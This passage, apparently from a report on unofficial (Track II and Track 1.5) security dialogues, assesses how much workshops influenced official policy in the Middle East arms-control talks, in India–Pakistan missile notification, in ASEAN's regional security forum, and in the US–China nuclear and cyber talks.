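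Many governments in this period had to find delegates to official talks on a subject in which they had almost no experts, and the workshops gave those delegates somewhere to learn and try out positions. The official talks gave the workshops a purpose, which made it easier to raise money and recruit participants. It is therefore hard to say how much of the progress in either was due to the other.

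The Israel–Jordan treaty of October 1994 illustrates the difficulty. In Article 4 the two governments committed to creating a Conference on Security and Cooperation in the Middle East, modelled on the European process that had reduced tension during the Cold War. The article uses the workshops' vocabulary, which makes it a good candidate for the influence that Kaye describes. But Jordanian and Israeli officials were using the same vocabulary in ACRS that year, so the drafters could have taken it from there. The idea reached step four of the five-step scale, where officials act on it, but the two governments never created the conference, although the treaty has lasted.

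ACRS broke down over Israel's nuclear weapons, which Israel neither confirms nor denies having. Egypt wanted them on the agenda and wanted Israel to commit to joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel wanted to start with confidence-building measures, such as notice of military exercises, and to leave nuclear weapons until the region was at peace. The dispute worsened as governments prepared for a spring 1995 conference on whether to extend the treaty indefinitely. ACRS held its last full session in December 1994, and the remaining expert meetings ended in 1995.

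More workshops would probably not have prevented this. Workshops are good at correcting misunderstandings, but Egypt and Israel already understood each other's position on sequence well, and each had good reasons for its own. If Israel accepted early talks on nuclear weapons, it would put its main deterrent in question while several neighbours were still formally at war with it. If Egypt accepted confidence-building first, it might never get to nuclear weapons, the subject it cared about.

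Unofficial dialogue continued after ACRS stopped, but its participants had no delegation to join or brief. According to RAND, the lack of progress between Israel and the Palestinians made it harder for Arabs and Israelis to meet in the region or raise money. Groups increasingly left Arab–Israeli issues aside and turned to Iran and Gulf security. Participants were also careful about sharing their ideas more widely, because advocating cooperation with Israel was still dangerous in much of the region.

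Supporters of the workshops could reply that they kept trained people available for the next official forum, but this helps only if the forum opens before those people retire. The closest successor to ACRS is a United Nations conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which first met in November 2019, without Israel. An officer who was 45 when ACRS last met in full would have been 70 by then.

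### India, Pakistan and notice of missile tests

In October 2005, India and Pakistan signed an agreement to notify each other at least three days before flight-testing a ballistic missile. RAND lists it among several confidence-building measures that participants in unofficial dialogues discussed before the governments put them into effect.

India and Pakistan first officially promised to notify each other of ballistic missile tests in February 1999, nine months after both had tested nuclear weapons. Their foreign secretaries signed a memorandum containing the promise at a summit in Lahore. Within months the two countries fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir, and they had a long military standoff in 2001 and 2002. They made the promise a formal agreement only after resuming peace talks in 2004.

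The agreement remained in use after the political conditions that produced it had ended. Pakistan notified India before a missile test in August 2019, six months after the two air forces had bombed each other's territory and a few weeks after India ended Kashmir's autonomy. On that evidence, the case reaches step five. But the agreement covers only ballistic missiles, so it did not apply in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan.

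It is hard to tell how much the workshops contributed to India and Pakistan's agreement in Lahore to notify each other of missile tests. The idea was discussed unofficially before officials adopted it, but diplomats could have copied it from the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of missile launches. The nuclear tests of 1998 also gave India and Pakistan an urgent reason to look for such measures, so they would probably have agreed to something similar without the workshops. The workshops more likely made the measure familiar, which gave officials who needed something to sign in Lahore an option that nobody found alarming.

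RAND also lists notice of military exercises, but in that case official policy may have come before the unofficial talks. India and Pakistan signed their first agreement on such notice in April 1991, and the Neemrana dialogue, the best-known unofficial series between the two countries, first met that October. Earlier unofficial meetings may have raised the idea, and later ones may have helped to improve it, but workshops do not always originate the proposals they discuss.

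One unofficial group had less success with a more ambitious proposal, a pipeline to carry natural gas from Iran through Pakistan to India. It would have supplied energy that India and Pakistan both needed and given them a shared interest in peace. Officials took up the idea when the peace process resumed, but India withdrew from the negotiations around 2009 after disputes about price and security, and Pakistan has not finished its part of the pipeline.

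The two proposals had similar origins, and their backers had equally good access to officials. Missile notices cost almost nothing, and either government can stop sending them at any time. The pipeline would have cost billions of dollars and let Pakistan cut off part of India's gas supply. Workshops can make officials familiar with either idea, but they do little to reduce the expense or risk of adopting it.

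### Why South Asian dialogues did better

Kaye concludes that the South Asian dialogues were somewhat more effective than the Middle Eastern ones, and gives several reasons. India and Pakistan recognise each other and exchange ambassadors, while many Arab governments treated normal relations with Israel as taboo. South Asians have more in common culturally, and the region has a stronger democratic tradition. People there also debated nuclear weapons openly after the 1998 tests. New South Asian policy centres took up the workshops' subjects, which made cooperation seem less like a foreign idea.

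She also observes that Arab governments were more willing than their publics to accept reconciliation with Israel, while in South Asia the public was more willing to reconcile than the governments were. An Egyptian official persuaded at a workshop therefore has to worry about the reaction at home, while an Indian official has to persuade his own army and intelligence service, which disliked measures that would make budgets and doctrines more visible.

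The date of the study probably affects the comparison too. Kaye published in August 2007, when India and Pakistan had been talking for three years and there was war in Iraq. In late 1994, with ACRS still meeting and Israel and Jordan at peace, an observer would probably have put the Middle East ahead. By the end of 2008, the Mumbai attacks had also halted the Indian–Pakistani talks. Part of the apparent difference between the regions may come from when each had official talks that workshops could contribute to.

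South Asian dialogues also had no regular way to pass ideas to government. Kaye found only informal, ad hoc contacts with officials, many of whom were suspicious of the dialogues. Southeast Asian organisers tried to solve this by setting up an unofficial body alongside an official one.

### An unofficial council for an official forum

During the 1980s, research institutes in the member states of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's main intergovernmental organisation, formed a network called ASEAN-ISIS. According to Rueland (2002), the need for a coordinated security policy was a major reason they worked together. He writes that by the early 1990s their scholars had become an "epistemic community", a network of experts whose knowledge gives them authority with policymakers. He thinks they had growing influence on economic and security policy.

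The best evidence for his view is the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF). In 1991 ASEAN-ISIS recommended that ASEAN use its foreign ministers' annual meetings with outside partners to discuss regional security. ASEAN's leaders endorsed security discussions in those meetings in January 1992, and the ARF first met in 1994. It brought the Southeast Asian states together with China, the United States, Japan, Russia and others, and it still meets every year.

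The institutes' proposal went through all five steps, but others were proposing similar talks. Australia and Canada had proposed regional security talks in 1990, and Japan's foreign minister proposed using the same ASEAN meetings in July 1991, weeks after the institutes did. The Cold War had just ended, and governments did not know how long American forces would stay or what China would do. ASEAN governments could adopt the institutes' proposal as their own because it came from Southeast Asian scholars and did not look like an attempt by Tokyo or Canberra to run the region.

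In 1993, institutes from ten countries founded the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP). *Evaluating Track II Approaches to Security Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific* (Simon 2001) describes its mission as preparing studies and recommendations for the governments in the ASEAN Regional Forum. National committees of scholars and former officials, joined by serving officials in a private capacity, run working groups and send memoranda to the forum. The officials' participation gives CSCAP good access to governments but makes some members reluctant to depart from their government's position.

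CSCAP's clearest success concerns "preventive diplomacy", which means diplomatic action to keep disputes from arising, turning violent or spreading. The ARF's founding governments announced in 1995 that the forum would move from confidence-building to preventive diplomacy, but they disagreed about what that involved. China in particular feared that it would allow outsiders to interfere in its disputes. In 1999 a CSCAP working group produced a definition and a list of principles. The ARF's ministers adopted a paper in July 2001 that follows the same outline. Under that outline, preventive diplomacy is voluntary and peaceful, respects sovereignty, and needs the consent of every state directly involved.

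This was an outcome contribution, since unofficial experts helped to write an official text, but it changed very little of what governments did. Every government could accept the definition, presumably because a state can withhold consent and so block preventive diplomacy that would embarrass it. The ARF has not used preventive diplomacy to settle any of the region's serious disputes, including those in the South China Sea. CSCAP helped the governments agree on a definition, but they still disagreed about when outsiders should act.

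CSCAP may have done more to change the people who took part. China joined in 1996, and its scholars and officials began regularly discussing security with neighbours whom Beijing had preferred to deal with one at a time. In 1997 China co-chaired an ARF meeting on confidence-building. But more Chinese diplomats attended the ARF than CSCAP, and they were learning the same habits there, so the official forum probably deserves most of the credit for any change.

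### When Track II mattered in Asia

Simon, writing in the year the ministers adopted their paper, found some support for the claim that expert networks help governments with new ideas, early warning and consensus. David Capie, a political scientist in New Zealand, was more sceptical. In *When does track two matter?* (2010), he doubted how much influence ASEAN-ISIS and CSCAP, two of the region's most praised networks, still had. He had studied them through extensive interviews, documents and his own observation of their work.

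His subtitle pairs "structure" with "agency", the two rival explanations of influence. Agency refers to the skill and persistence of the people in the network, and structure to circumstances they did not control. Theorists divide similarly. Stone (2011) notes that liberal scholars of international relations tend to see think tanks as governments' tools, with little independent influence, while constructivists, who emphasise ideas and identity, think research communities help a region form its understanding of itself.

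The history of the ARF supports the structural explanation more than the other. The same institutes, with many of the same leaders, had much more effect in 1991 than they did ten or fifteen years later. Their skill and contacts had not declined, and their access had improved because they now had a council officially created to advise the forum. But in 1991 governments wanted a new institution and had not yet designed one. This was a window of opportunity, a period when leaders already want a policy change and are open to outside proposals.

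Once established, the ARF had its own meetings of officials and its own procedures, and its members could act only by consensus. Foreign ministries had also gained people who understood confidence-building, partly because scholars had spent years teaching them. As a result, officials needed the institutes' advice less and could agree on little of it. This explanation rests mainly on the order of events, and a historian with access to ASEAN's files might find that the memoranda mattered more than they seem to have.

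## US–China nuclear dialogues

Southeast Asia's research institutes lost influence once governments had their own security forum. American and Chinese nuclear experts, by contrast, worked while their governments held almost no official talks on nuclear weapons. Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed in 1997 to start a high-level nuclear dialogue, but China was then reluctant to hold one. After President Bush raised the idea again with President Hu in 2006, the two defence ministries held a single experts' seminar, at the Pentagon in April 2008. Later that year, China postponed the next session because of an American arms sale to Taiwan.

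Unofficial meetings took the place of the missing official talks. Participants explained their own government's nuclear policy to counterparts who might pass the explanation on to their own officials, and they reported home on what the other side feared. Drafting proposals was secondary. The meetings' influence therefore depends mainly on whether this information reached officials and changed what they did.

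### Fifteen years in Beijing and Hawaii

The main series began in Beijing in April 2004, and a companion series in Hawaii followed in 2005. In *Taking Stock*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Roberts (2020) puts the cost at about $5 million over 15 years. The Pentagon paid through its Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with threats from weapons of mass destruction. Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, wanted each country to "demystify" its military for the other.

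The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran the earliest meetings. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, and the Naval Postgraduate School later took over most of the American side. The main Chinese host was a foundation with close ties to the military. The Beijing meetings were formal and grew from 29 people in 2004 to more than 80. The Hawaii meetings had a larger share of academics and left more time for discussing concepts and working through hypothetical crises.

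Serving officials from both countries attended, which made the series Track 1.5. From 2009, the Chinese officials included officers of the force that operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. At first these officers sat against the back wall and rarely spoke, but some later presented papers. Americans had very few other chances to meet them.

Roberts counts 22 meetings, eleven in each place. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, list the same eleven Beijing rounds but add a March 2017 meeting in Washington, which would make 23. They also describe the series as twice-yearly, although 22 meetings in 15 years is closer to three every two years.

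Chinese participants raised missile defence most often. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on the few missiles that would survive an attack. The missile defence debate of the 1960s used the formula sN − D for retaliation, where N is a country's warheads, s the share that would survive a first strike, and D the number the attacker's defences can stop. The formula shows why a small defence worries a small nuclear power. In an invented example where a tenth of warheads survive and the defences can stop ten, a country with 1,500 warheads could land 140 in retaliation instead of 150, while a country with 200 could land ten instead of 20. American officials used to reassure Beijing that their defences could not stop a large attack, but Chinese experts replied that China was not planning a large attack.

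The Chinese side also wanted Washington to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country could still devastate the other after being attacked. American participants readily agreed that this was a fact, but said no president could announce it because Congress would object and Japan might doubt American protection. The two sides also discussed Taiwan, North Korea, nuclear secrecy, and attacks on satellites and computer networks.

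### What the American side learned

The participants spent four or five years, about a third of the life of the series, agreeing on what basic words meant. To Chinese experts, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so they heard a threat when an American said that the United States wanted to strengthen it. They took "strategic stability" to cover the whole relationship between the two countries, while Americans used it for avoiding nuclear crises and arms races. These misunderstandings would have caused trouble in official talks too, and experts could resolve them without the risk of a minister losing patience.

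Some of what the Americans learned was more specific. *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler, 2014), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, describes a series of presentations by Chinese experts on the SM-3, an advanced American interceptor carried on warships. The experts feared that ships stationed near the American coast could use it to shoot down the missiles China had left after being attacked. Most Americans had not realised that this was a Chinese concern, because the US Navy did not routinely expect to put ships there for that purpose.

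In 2008 the Americans learned that Chinese leaders had reviewed whether to keep the no-first-use promise, drop it or attach conditions. According to Roberts, Chinese participants said that the leaders had decided to keep it and to address any weakness first by improving their missiles rather than building many more. This was valuable because China published so little. Official documents showed that the promise still stood, but not that leaders had discussed dropping it.

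The most important correction came from the Americans. Some Chinese participants thought that destroying American satellites early in a war would de-escalate it, because American forces depend on satellites and Washington would have to give up. The Americans told them that such an attack would be highly escalatory and could in some circumstances even justify a nuclear response. The Chinese participants seemed unconvinced. Santoro and Gromoll do not date the exchange or say whether anyone changed a war plan afterwards. But a Chinese planner who held the mistaken belief could have started a nuclear war by accident, so even a small chance that the correction reached such a planner was valuable.

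The series also revealed incompatible beliefs about Taiwan that neither side could correct. Each expected the other to have to decide whether to escalate, and each thought its own threats to escalate would be more credible because it cared more about the outcome.

It is hard to tell how far to trust this information. Chinese participants sometimes disagreed with each other in front of the Americans, which suggests they were not all reciting a script, but Wheeler thinks it may be impossible to know how closely their disagreements matched the debate inside the government. He also describes a lot of repetition, a language barrier, and complaints so familiar that the American organisers called them "boilerplate". Information can also have unwelcome effects. When Americans said they were worried by China's practice of basing nuclear and conventional missiles together, they heard that their worry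 made China more confident in the practice.

China's later nuclear expansion is a harder test of what the Americans learned. Chinese participants had repeatedly said that China would not seek parity with the United States. In 2021 researchers found more than 100 new missile silos under construction in China's western desert. In its annual reports, the Pentagon estimated that China had warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. The 2024 figure is still far below the American total, so the statements about parity may have been true, but anyone who took them to mean that China would keep a small force was wrong.

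Chinese participants did warn that the size of their force would depend on American defences and precision weapons, and that China, unlike the Soviet Union, could afford an arms race. An attentive listener would therefore have expected the force to grow, though probably not so quickly. The Chinese experts may not have known how quickly it would grow either, since a few Party leaders and officers make such decisions.

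Roberts calls the Pentagon's series "essentially the only game in town", which is only partly true. American and Chinese scientists had discussed arms control under their national academies since 1988. The State Department sponsored another series in California from 1998 to 2016, and Chinese officers spoke at American conferences on deterrence. Without the Pentagon's series, Americans would still have learned many of the same things, including Chinese views on no-first-use. But they would have had much less contact with China's missile force and fewer chances to meet the same people year after year, and those contacts probably produced the best information.

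### Waiting for conditions to ripen

Santoro and Gromoll say the series had two aims, to learn what China wanted and feared and to prepare for official talks. Roberts remembers it starting without clearly defined objectives, out of a wish to find out what was possible. If he is right, official talks became the measure of success only after the series had started, so it would be a little unfair to call the whole effort a failure for not producing them.

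China's standard answer was that it would begin official talks "when the conditions are ripe". Its representatives never explained what the conditions were, but they did give reasons for refusing. They expected American officials to press for details of China's forces, and they saw secrecy as protection, because an attacker who does not know how many missiles there are cannot be sure of destroying them. One Chinese participant compared the American requests to a house guest asking to look in the bedroom closets. China's representatives also did not want nuclear weapons to dominate relations with Washington, as they had dominated Washington's relations with Moscow.

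Many of the Chinese experts disagreed with their government. After Presidents Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands in 2013, several told the Americans they would recommend official talks. Roberts writes that the Party rejected the "apparently unanimous" advice of its experts. One Chinese participant said Beijing "was not listening to us".

The recommendation probably reached step three of the five-step scale, since Chinese leaders seem to have known of it, but they decided against it. The Soviet scientists at Pugwash had been in a similar position, but Brezhnev wanted an agreement with the United States. The Chinese leaders of the 2010s did not want this one, and the experts' advice could not change that.

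The series may even have made official talks less attractive to Beijing. Chinese participants began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well. For example, during a dispute over THAAD, an American missile defence system in South Korea, Washington offered China an official technical briefing, and China declined. The Track 1.5 meeting then included a briefing on the system, where Chinese participants asked detailed questions, so China got much of the information without holding official talks.

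Invented numbers can illustrate this argument. If official talks gave China information worth 10 and did it 8 worth of harm through pressure to reveal its own secrets, Beijing would accept them. If unofficial meetings already supplied 6 of the 10, official talks would add only 4 and do the same harm, so Beijing would refuse. On this reasoning, Washington could get official talks by threatening to stop the unofficial ones.

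That threat works only if China would lose less from official talks than it gains from the information, and the record suggests that it would lose more. China avoided official talks after the 1997 agreement, seven years before the unofficial series began. It also refused an American invitation to join arms control talks with Russia in 2020, after the series had ended. Relations were much worse by then, so the refusal is weak evidence of what China would have done in calmer years. Still, the unofficial meetings were probably not the main reason for the lack of official ones.

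### The decision to stop

American officials had warned for years that they would not support the unofficial talks forever. Santoro and Gromoll attribute the 2019 decision to suspend the series to China's refusal to start official talks, its failure to host a Beijing round in 2018 or 2019, and the falling rank of the Chinese participants in Hawaii. No officer from the missile force attended the 2019 round. Roberts adds that each meeting was producing fewer new insights, that the Pentagon agency wanted the money for dialogues with allies, and that American officials felt they had to carry out their threat to end support.

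Accounts differ on the date because the decision came in two parts. The American side gave China until March 2020 to reschedule the Beijing round. China did not, and Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, gives that month as the formal end in her chapter of Roberts's collection.

She also gives causes that the American explanations mostly leave out. China postponed the 2018 meeting after the United States imposed sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department and its head. Chinese participants found it harder to get visas, and American officials harassed several of them at airports. So US actions were partly responsible for the drop in Chinese attendance that Washington gave as a reason for stopping.

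### Four assessments, mostly by people who took part

The main assessments agree on most of the facts but differ in how much weight they give to understanding that did not lead to an agreement.

| Assessment | Connection with the series | Learning Chinese views | Opening official talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler | His institute helped to organise the early Beijing meetings | "Modest and slow", but worth continuing | Not his main question |
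| Santoro and Gromoll | Both attended, and Santoro helped to organise | Rare and significant information | Failed |
| Roberts | Attended most meetings and briefly helped to organise | Exceeded expectations | Failed, though success may never have been realistic |
| Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* | Helped to organise | Better understanding, but little problem-solving | Failed |

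Wheeler is the closest to an outsider, though he wrote for an institute with a stake in the series and thanked two of its participants for comments. He assessed what the United States could expect to learn from such talks, as part of a wider study of China's nuclear programme that Congress had ordered. He expected the talks to reveal nothing that China wanted to hide. His paper came out in September 2014, after 15 rounds, so he could not judge how the series ended.

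The other authors were partly judging their own work, and the agency that had paid for the meetings also paid for Santoro and Gromoll's assessment, so their praise carries somewhat less weight. They had less reason to invent failures, so we can be fairly confident about the disappointments they report. Roberts lists several, including the lack of any shared understanding of the risks or of measures to reduce them. Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official who attended many of the meetings, writes in the same collection that nearly two decades of dialogue did too little to stop the slide towards confrontation.

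Accounts also differ on which side gained more. Some American experts thought that China had learned to criticise American policy more effectively. Santoro and Gromoll accept that China received more information, but say that most of it was already public, while the smaller amount the United States received was hard to find elsewhere. This is a good argument, but Santoro used it again in 2022 to encourage sponsors to pay for new talks, writing that sponsors needed to know that neither side got more than the other.

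Santoro was more doubtful about influence by then. He asked whether the dialogues had moved the governments slightly closer to official talks or had been "talk shops" for people who could not change a leader's mind, and called the question "most certainly unanswerable". That may be too pessimistic. Archives could one day show whether Chinese leaders read their experts' reports. Influence in Washington would be easier to trace, because the organisers briefed government staffs and two military commands after each round, and a researcher could ask those officials what they did with the briefings. The accounts by Roberts and by Santoro and Gromoll relied instead on meeting reports, notes and the writers' own experience.

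### Shanghai and the official talks of 2023–24

Experts kept meeting occasionally after the series ended. Some met in Beijing in late 2019 without the kind of government sponsorship the series had, and about a dozen from each country held an online workshop in September 2020. The next detailed meeting on nuclear weapons was in Shanghai in March 2024, and the Pacific Forum was its American organiser. Reuters reported that June that about half a dozen Americans attended, including former officials, and that the Chinese delegation included several retired officers. The State Department knew of the meeting but did not take part. The talks were Track II by the definitions used here, although Reuters called them semi-official.

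Santoro told Reuters that the Chinese delegates were "absolutely convinced" they could win a conventional war over Taiwan without nuclear weapons. They also said China would not make nuclear threats over the island. The assurance drew attention because the Pentagon had said in 2023 that Beijing might consider using nuclear weapons if defeat in Taiwan threatened the Party's rule.

The assurance is weak evidence of what China would do. The delegates could not commit their government, and they based their statement on confidence that China would win, whereas the danger the Pentagon described would arise if China were losing. A government secretly planning nuclear threats would also have wanted its experts to deny it, so the denial does little to show whether China was planning them.

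The message was not new either. Yao recalls an understanding from the early dialogues that nuclear weapons would have little or no role in a conflict over Taiwan. In a later meeting, Chinese participants asked whether the no-first-use promise covers Taiwan at all, since Beijing regards the island as part of China. The Shanghai meeting would have been more useful if the delegates had answered that question or said what China would do if an invasion failed. Even so, it is reassuring that experts close to the military described nuclear threats as unnecessary, because one might have expected them to preserve the threat.

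Four months earlier, on 6 November 2023, American and Chinese arms control officials had finally held official talks in Washington, shortly before a summit at which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to reopen military channels. The old series deserves little credit for the talks. Some of its Chinese members had argued for such a meeting for ten years without success, and by late 2023 both governments wanted something to show before the summit.

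No second meeting followed the one in Washington. American officials complained that China had not responded to their proposals for reducing risks, and in July 2024 China suspended the talks because of arms sales to Taiwan, as it had in 2008. Arms sales had also strained some meetings in the Track 1.5 series but rarely delayed them for long, perhaps because cancelling an unofficial meeting sends a weaker signal than cancelling an official one. This resilience is an advantage of an unofficial channel, although the 2018 postponement shows that it had limits.

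Santoro told Reuters that the organisers were planning more discussions for 2025. The official positions barely changed that year. When President Trump said in August that he wanted China to join talks on nuclear reductions, China's foreign ministry called the idea neither reasonable nor realistic. Beijing still held that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first. In February 2026 New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired. Chinese participants in the old series had warned that if the United States and Russia began to build up again, China might have to follow.

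### Looking for a change of policy

The series may have influenced the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, which made strategic stability with China a goal. The dialogue had discussed that subject for years. Roberts had taken part in the meetings and was the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear and missile defence policy from 2009 to 2013. He therefore brought what he had learned into office, as organisers hope participants will. But he had helped to write a report on China and nuclear weapons in 2000, before the series began, and would probably have brought similar ideas anyway. He does not claim that the review resulted from the dialogue.

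He judges that American policy was "not adaptive" to what the meetings revealed. Washington did not change its assurances after Chinese experts explained that these were unconvincing, and it never gave a clear answer on mutual vulnerability. The information easily reached step three in Washington because officials often attended the meetings, but it mostly went no further. Administrations had stronger reasons to maintain their missile defence policy, chiefly North Korea, than to ease Chinese fears about it.

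A proposal with supporters on both sides did no better. At the Beijing round of November 2010, Hu Side, the former head of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, suggested a way to build confidence on missile defence. Linton Brooks, a retired American arms negotiator, expanded the idea in Hawaii the next year, proposing that government technical experts from both countries spend several days together working out what American defences could do against Chinese missiles. In 2020, Dunn still listed a joint study of missile defence among the missed opportunities.

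Advance notice of missile launches is perhaps the most likely case of the dialogue influencing China. The subject was on the dialogue's agenda, and American officials later proposed a notification arrangement to Beijing. In September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific and told the United States beforehand, which the Pentagon welcomed. But China had agreed to exchange launch notices with Russia in 2009, so its officers already knew how the practice worked. A long-range test over the ocean also calls for some warning to ships and aircraft. The unofficial meetings may have made it easier for Beijing to notify Washington, but there is no published evidence that anyone in China decided to do so because of them.

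## US–China cyber and military dialogues

Officials sometimes use unofficial meetings to test their own ideas. They raise a possible arrangement, watch how the other side reacts, and take whatever looks acceptable into formal negotiations. This helps them predict the other side's answer by asking a question they can easily disown, whereas a government whose formal offer is refused has revealed what it wants and gained nothing.

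A former White House official says that the Biden administration did this to reopen military talks with China. American and Chinese experts had been meeting on cyber security for almost six years when Presidents Obama and Xi unexpectedly reached an agreement about hacking in September 2015. The agreement covered many of the same subjects as the meetings, but Americans close to the negotiations credit something else.

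### The cyber dialogue

China proposed the cyber talks in 2009 to counter growing American complaints about Chinese hacking, according to the RAND study *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos 2016). The American host was the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which also ran the earliest nuclear meetings. The Chinese host was the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which Western analysts regard as part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

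Harold and colleagues count nine rounds of the dialogue between December 2009 and February 2015, while CSIS (2011) dates the launch to 2010. A tenth round took place in January 2017 and another that November. The series belongs under Track 1.5 because government personnel took part. At the fourth round, in May 2011, the American delegation included people from the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security, and the Chinese delegation included people from the foreign ministry, the police ministry and the military.

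The participants discussed who should govern the internet, what rules states should follow, and when a cyberattack would count as a use of force. They also worked through hypothetical attacks to see what each side would expect of the other. Some of the work was correcting errors. At the June 2012 round, a Chinese analyst cited, as proof of American hacking, a news story that the State Department had broken into al-Qaeda websites in Yemen. The department had actually bought advertisements. Adam Segal, a cyber specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations who attended, thought the main lesson of that round was the need for official contacts and crisis procedures. He reports in *U.S. and China in Cyberspace* that the participants were not even sure how many hotlines the two countries already had.

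The most serious dispute was over the theft of business secrets. American officials accept that governments spy on each other for national security, but object when a government steals from foreign companies to help its own. Chinese participants understood the complaint but would not discuss whether this kind of spying was legitimate. Lemos (2012) noted in *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying* that the two sides had not agreed to limit espionage. Harold and colleagues found that both sides' positions had hardly moved in nine rounds of talks.

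### What the presidents agreed

Obama announced the agreement with Xi on 25 September 2015 (White House 2015). Under it, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. Carnegie Endowment (2021) calls this the first time any Chinese leader had recognised the American distinction between hacking for commercial gain and hacking for national security. The presidents also made several less well-known commitments.

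| Subject | In the unofficial talks by 2015 | In the September 2015 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of business secrets | Chinese participants would not say whether it was legitimate | Neither government will conduct or knowingly support it |
| Crisis communication | Participants saw an urgent need for it | A hotline |
| Cybercrime | Chinese analysts named it as a possible area of cooperation | Timely replies to requests for help, with a high-level review twice a year |
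| Rules for governments | Long discussion, no agreement | A joint effort to identify rules, and a group of senior experts |
| Military cyber operations | Chinese participants asked what counts as a cyberweapon | No regular talks between the two militaries |

The match is fairly close, but anyone negotiating a cyber agreement in 2015 would probably have written a similar list. The United States had already agreed on a cyber hotline with Russia. American and Chinese officials had also discussed cyber issues in a working group from 2013 until May 2014, when China walked out. The unofficial series paused around the time of those official talks, so for a while it was not the two governments' main channel for exchanging views.

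In 2012 the organisers issued a joint statement, quoted in Rosenzweig's *US-China Cyber Dialogue*, claiming that their agreements had "directly promoted" cooperation between the two countries. This was three years before the presidents' agreement, when there was little official cooperation.

### Indictments and the threat of sanctions

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies and a trade union, and China left the working group in response. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people who profit from hacking. Two months later American officials said Chinese hackers had taken the personal data of more than 22 million people from the government's personnel office. At the end of August, Fortune (2015) cited a Washington Post report that the White House might decide on sanctions against Chinese companies within two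 weeks. Xi was due in Washington in September for his first state visit.

Beijing quickly sent Meng Jianzhu, who oversaw China's domestic security agencies. On his last night in Washington, 11 September, a problem at the security gate kept the junior Chinese officials out of the White House grounds, so about two dozen people negotiated in a hotel until three in the morning (Los Angeles Times, 2017). The American side said privately that it would not pursue sanctions. Two former US officials who took part told the newspaper that China gave way because it feared sanctions would spoil the visit.

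They had some reason to say so, since it makes their own government look effective. James Lewis had the opposite incentive, because his programme at CSIS ran the unofficial dialogue and he could have claimed some credit for the agreement. Yet his 2015 CSIS commentary, *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement*, credits the indictments and the threat of sanctions and does not mention the dialogue. Harold and colleagues describe the dialogue in detail but do not list it among the possible reasons for China's decision. Apart from American pressure, they suggest that stolen designs may have been worth less to China than expected, and that Xi may have wanted more control over hackers who worked for private profit.

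The dialogue might still have influenced the Americans' choice of method, but at most by confirming a plan they already had. American officials had mentioned sanctions and indictments in a paper they gave to China in December 2013. At the February 2015 round, a Chinese delegate remarked that the United States was the only country that nobody could effectively sanction. An American who heard this could infer that Beijing felt exposed, and Obama signed the sanctions order less than two months later.

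CICIR also had unusually good access to the people making the decision. If it belongs to the Ministry of State Security, its superiors probably answered to Meng, whom Xi sent to Washington. That access made influence possible, but nobody has produced a memo, briefing or witness showing that anyone used it.

### Forecasts that failed

In May 2015 the RAND researchers tested several ideas in research interviews with officials, officers and scholars in Beijing. The interviews were not a dialogue series, but the researchers could test proposals in the same way, and we know what happened afterward.

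Most interviewees did not think an agreement with the United States was plausible or particularly necessary, but Xi made one four months later. The interviewees were much more receptive to a mutual promise not to attack or spy on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The September agreement contained no such promise, although both governments welcomed a UN report that recommended rules on the subject. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into energy, water and transport networks in the United States, apparently to prepare for sabotage.

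One suggestion did match what happened later. Several interviewees at government-linked institutes said that China could return to official talks without losing face if the two sides gave them a new name and setting. The presidents then created new bodies instead of reviving the working group. When American and Chinese officials held their first expert meeting on cyber rules in May 2016, a State Department spokeswoman said it had "different people, different scope, different process", Defense Daily reported.

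The interviewees may have predicted the procedure better than the substance because it was closer to their own work. A researcher at a government institute knows how his ministry saves face but not what a president will give up two weeks before a state visit. Obama's sanctions order was already public in May, but reports that the White House might soon use it against Chinese companies did not appear until the end of August. An official who tests an idea unofficially therefore learns what the other side's experts think at the time, which can be a poor guide to what leaders will do once conditions change.

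### Whether China kept its promise

Security firms at first reported a marked decline in Chinese hacks on American companies. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of one such firm, CrowdStrike, said in April 2017 that they had fallen by more than 90 per cent in a year and a half. But investigators can count only the intrusions they detect, and Chinese hackers had been notoriously careless, so they had room to get better at hiding. Harold and colleagues cite a report that Xi had called for better technique after Obama complained to him in 2013. Some of the decline may reflect better concealment, and some may have come from Xi's reorganisation of the military, which he had his own reasons for.

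By November 2017 the Americans at the unofficial dialogue were warning of "backsliding". *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal, 2017) explains that Chinese hackers seemed to be targeting technology with both civilian and military uses, which the agreement might not cover. Segal did not hear a Chinese response. *CSIS' Lewis* (Mitchell, 2018) reports that Lewis said in July 2018 that most people thought the agreement was holding. Inside Cybersecurity contrasts his view with the conclusions reached that year by the US Trade Representative, who was building the case for tariffs on China. That December the Justice Department charged two hackers whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, and American officials said that China had broken the agreement.

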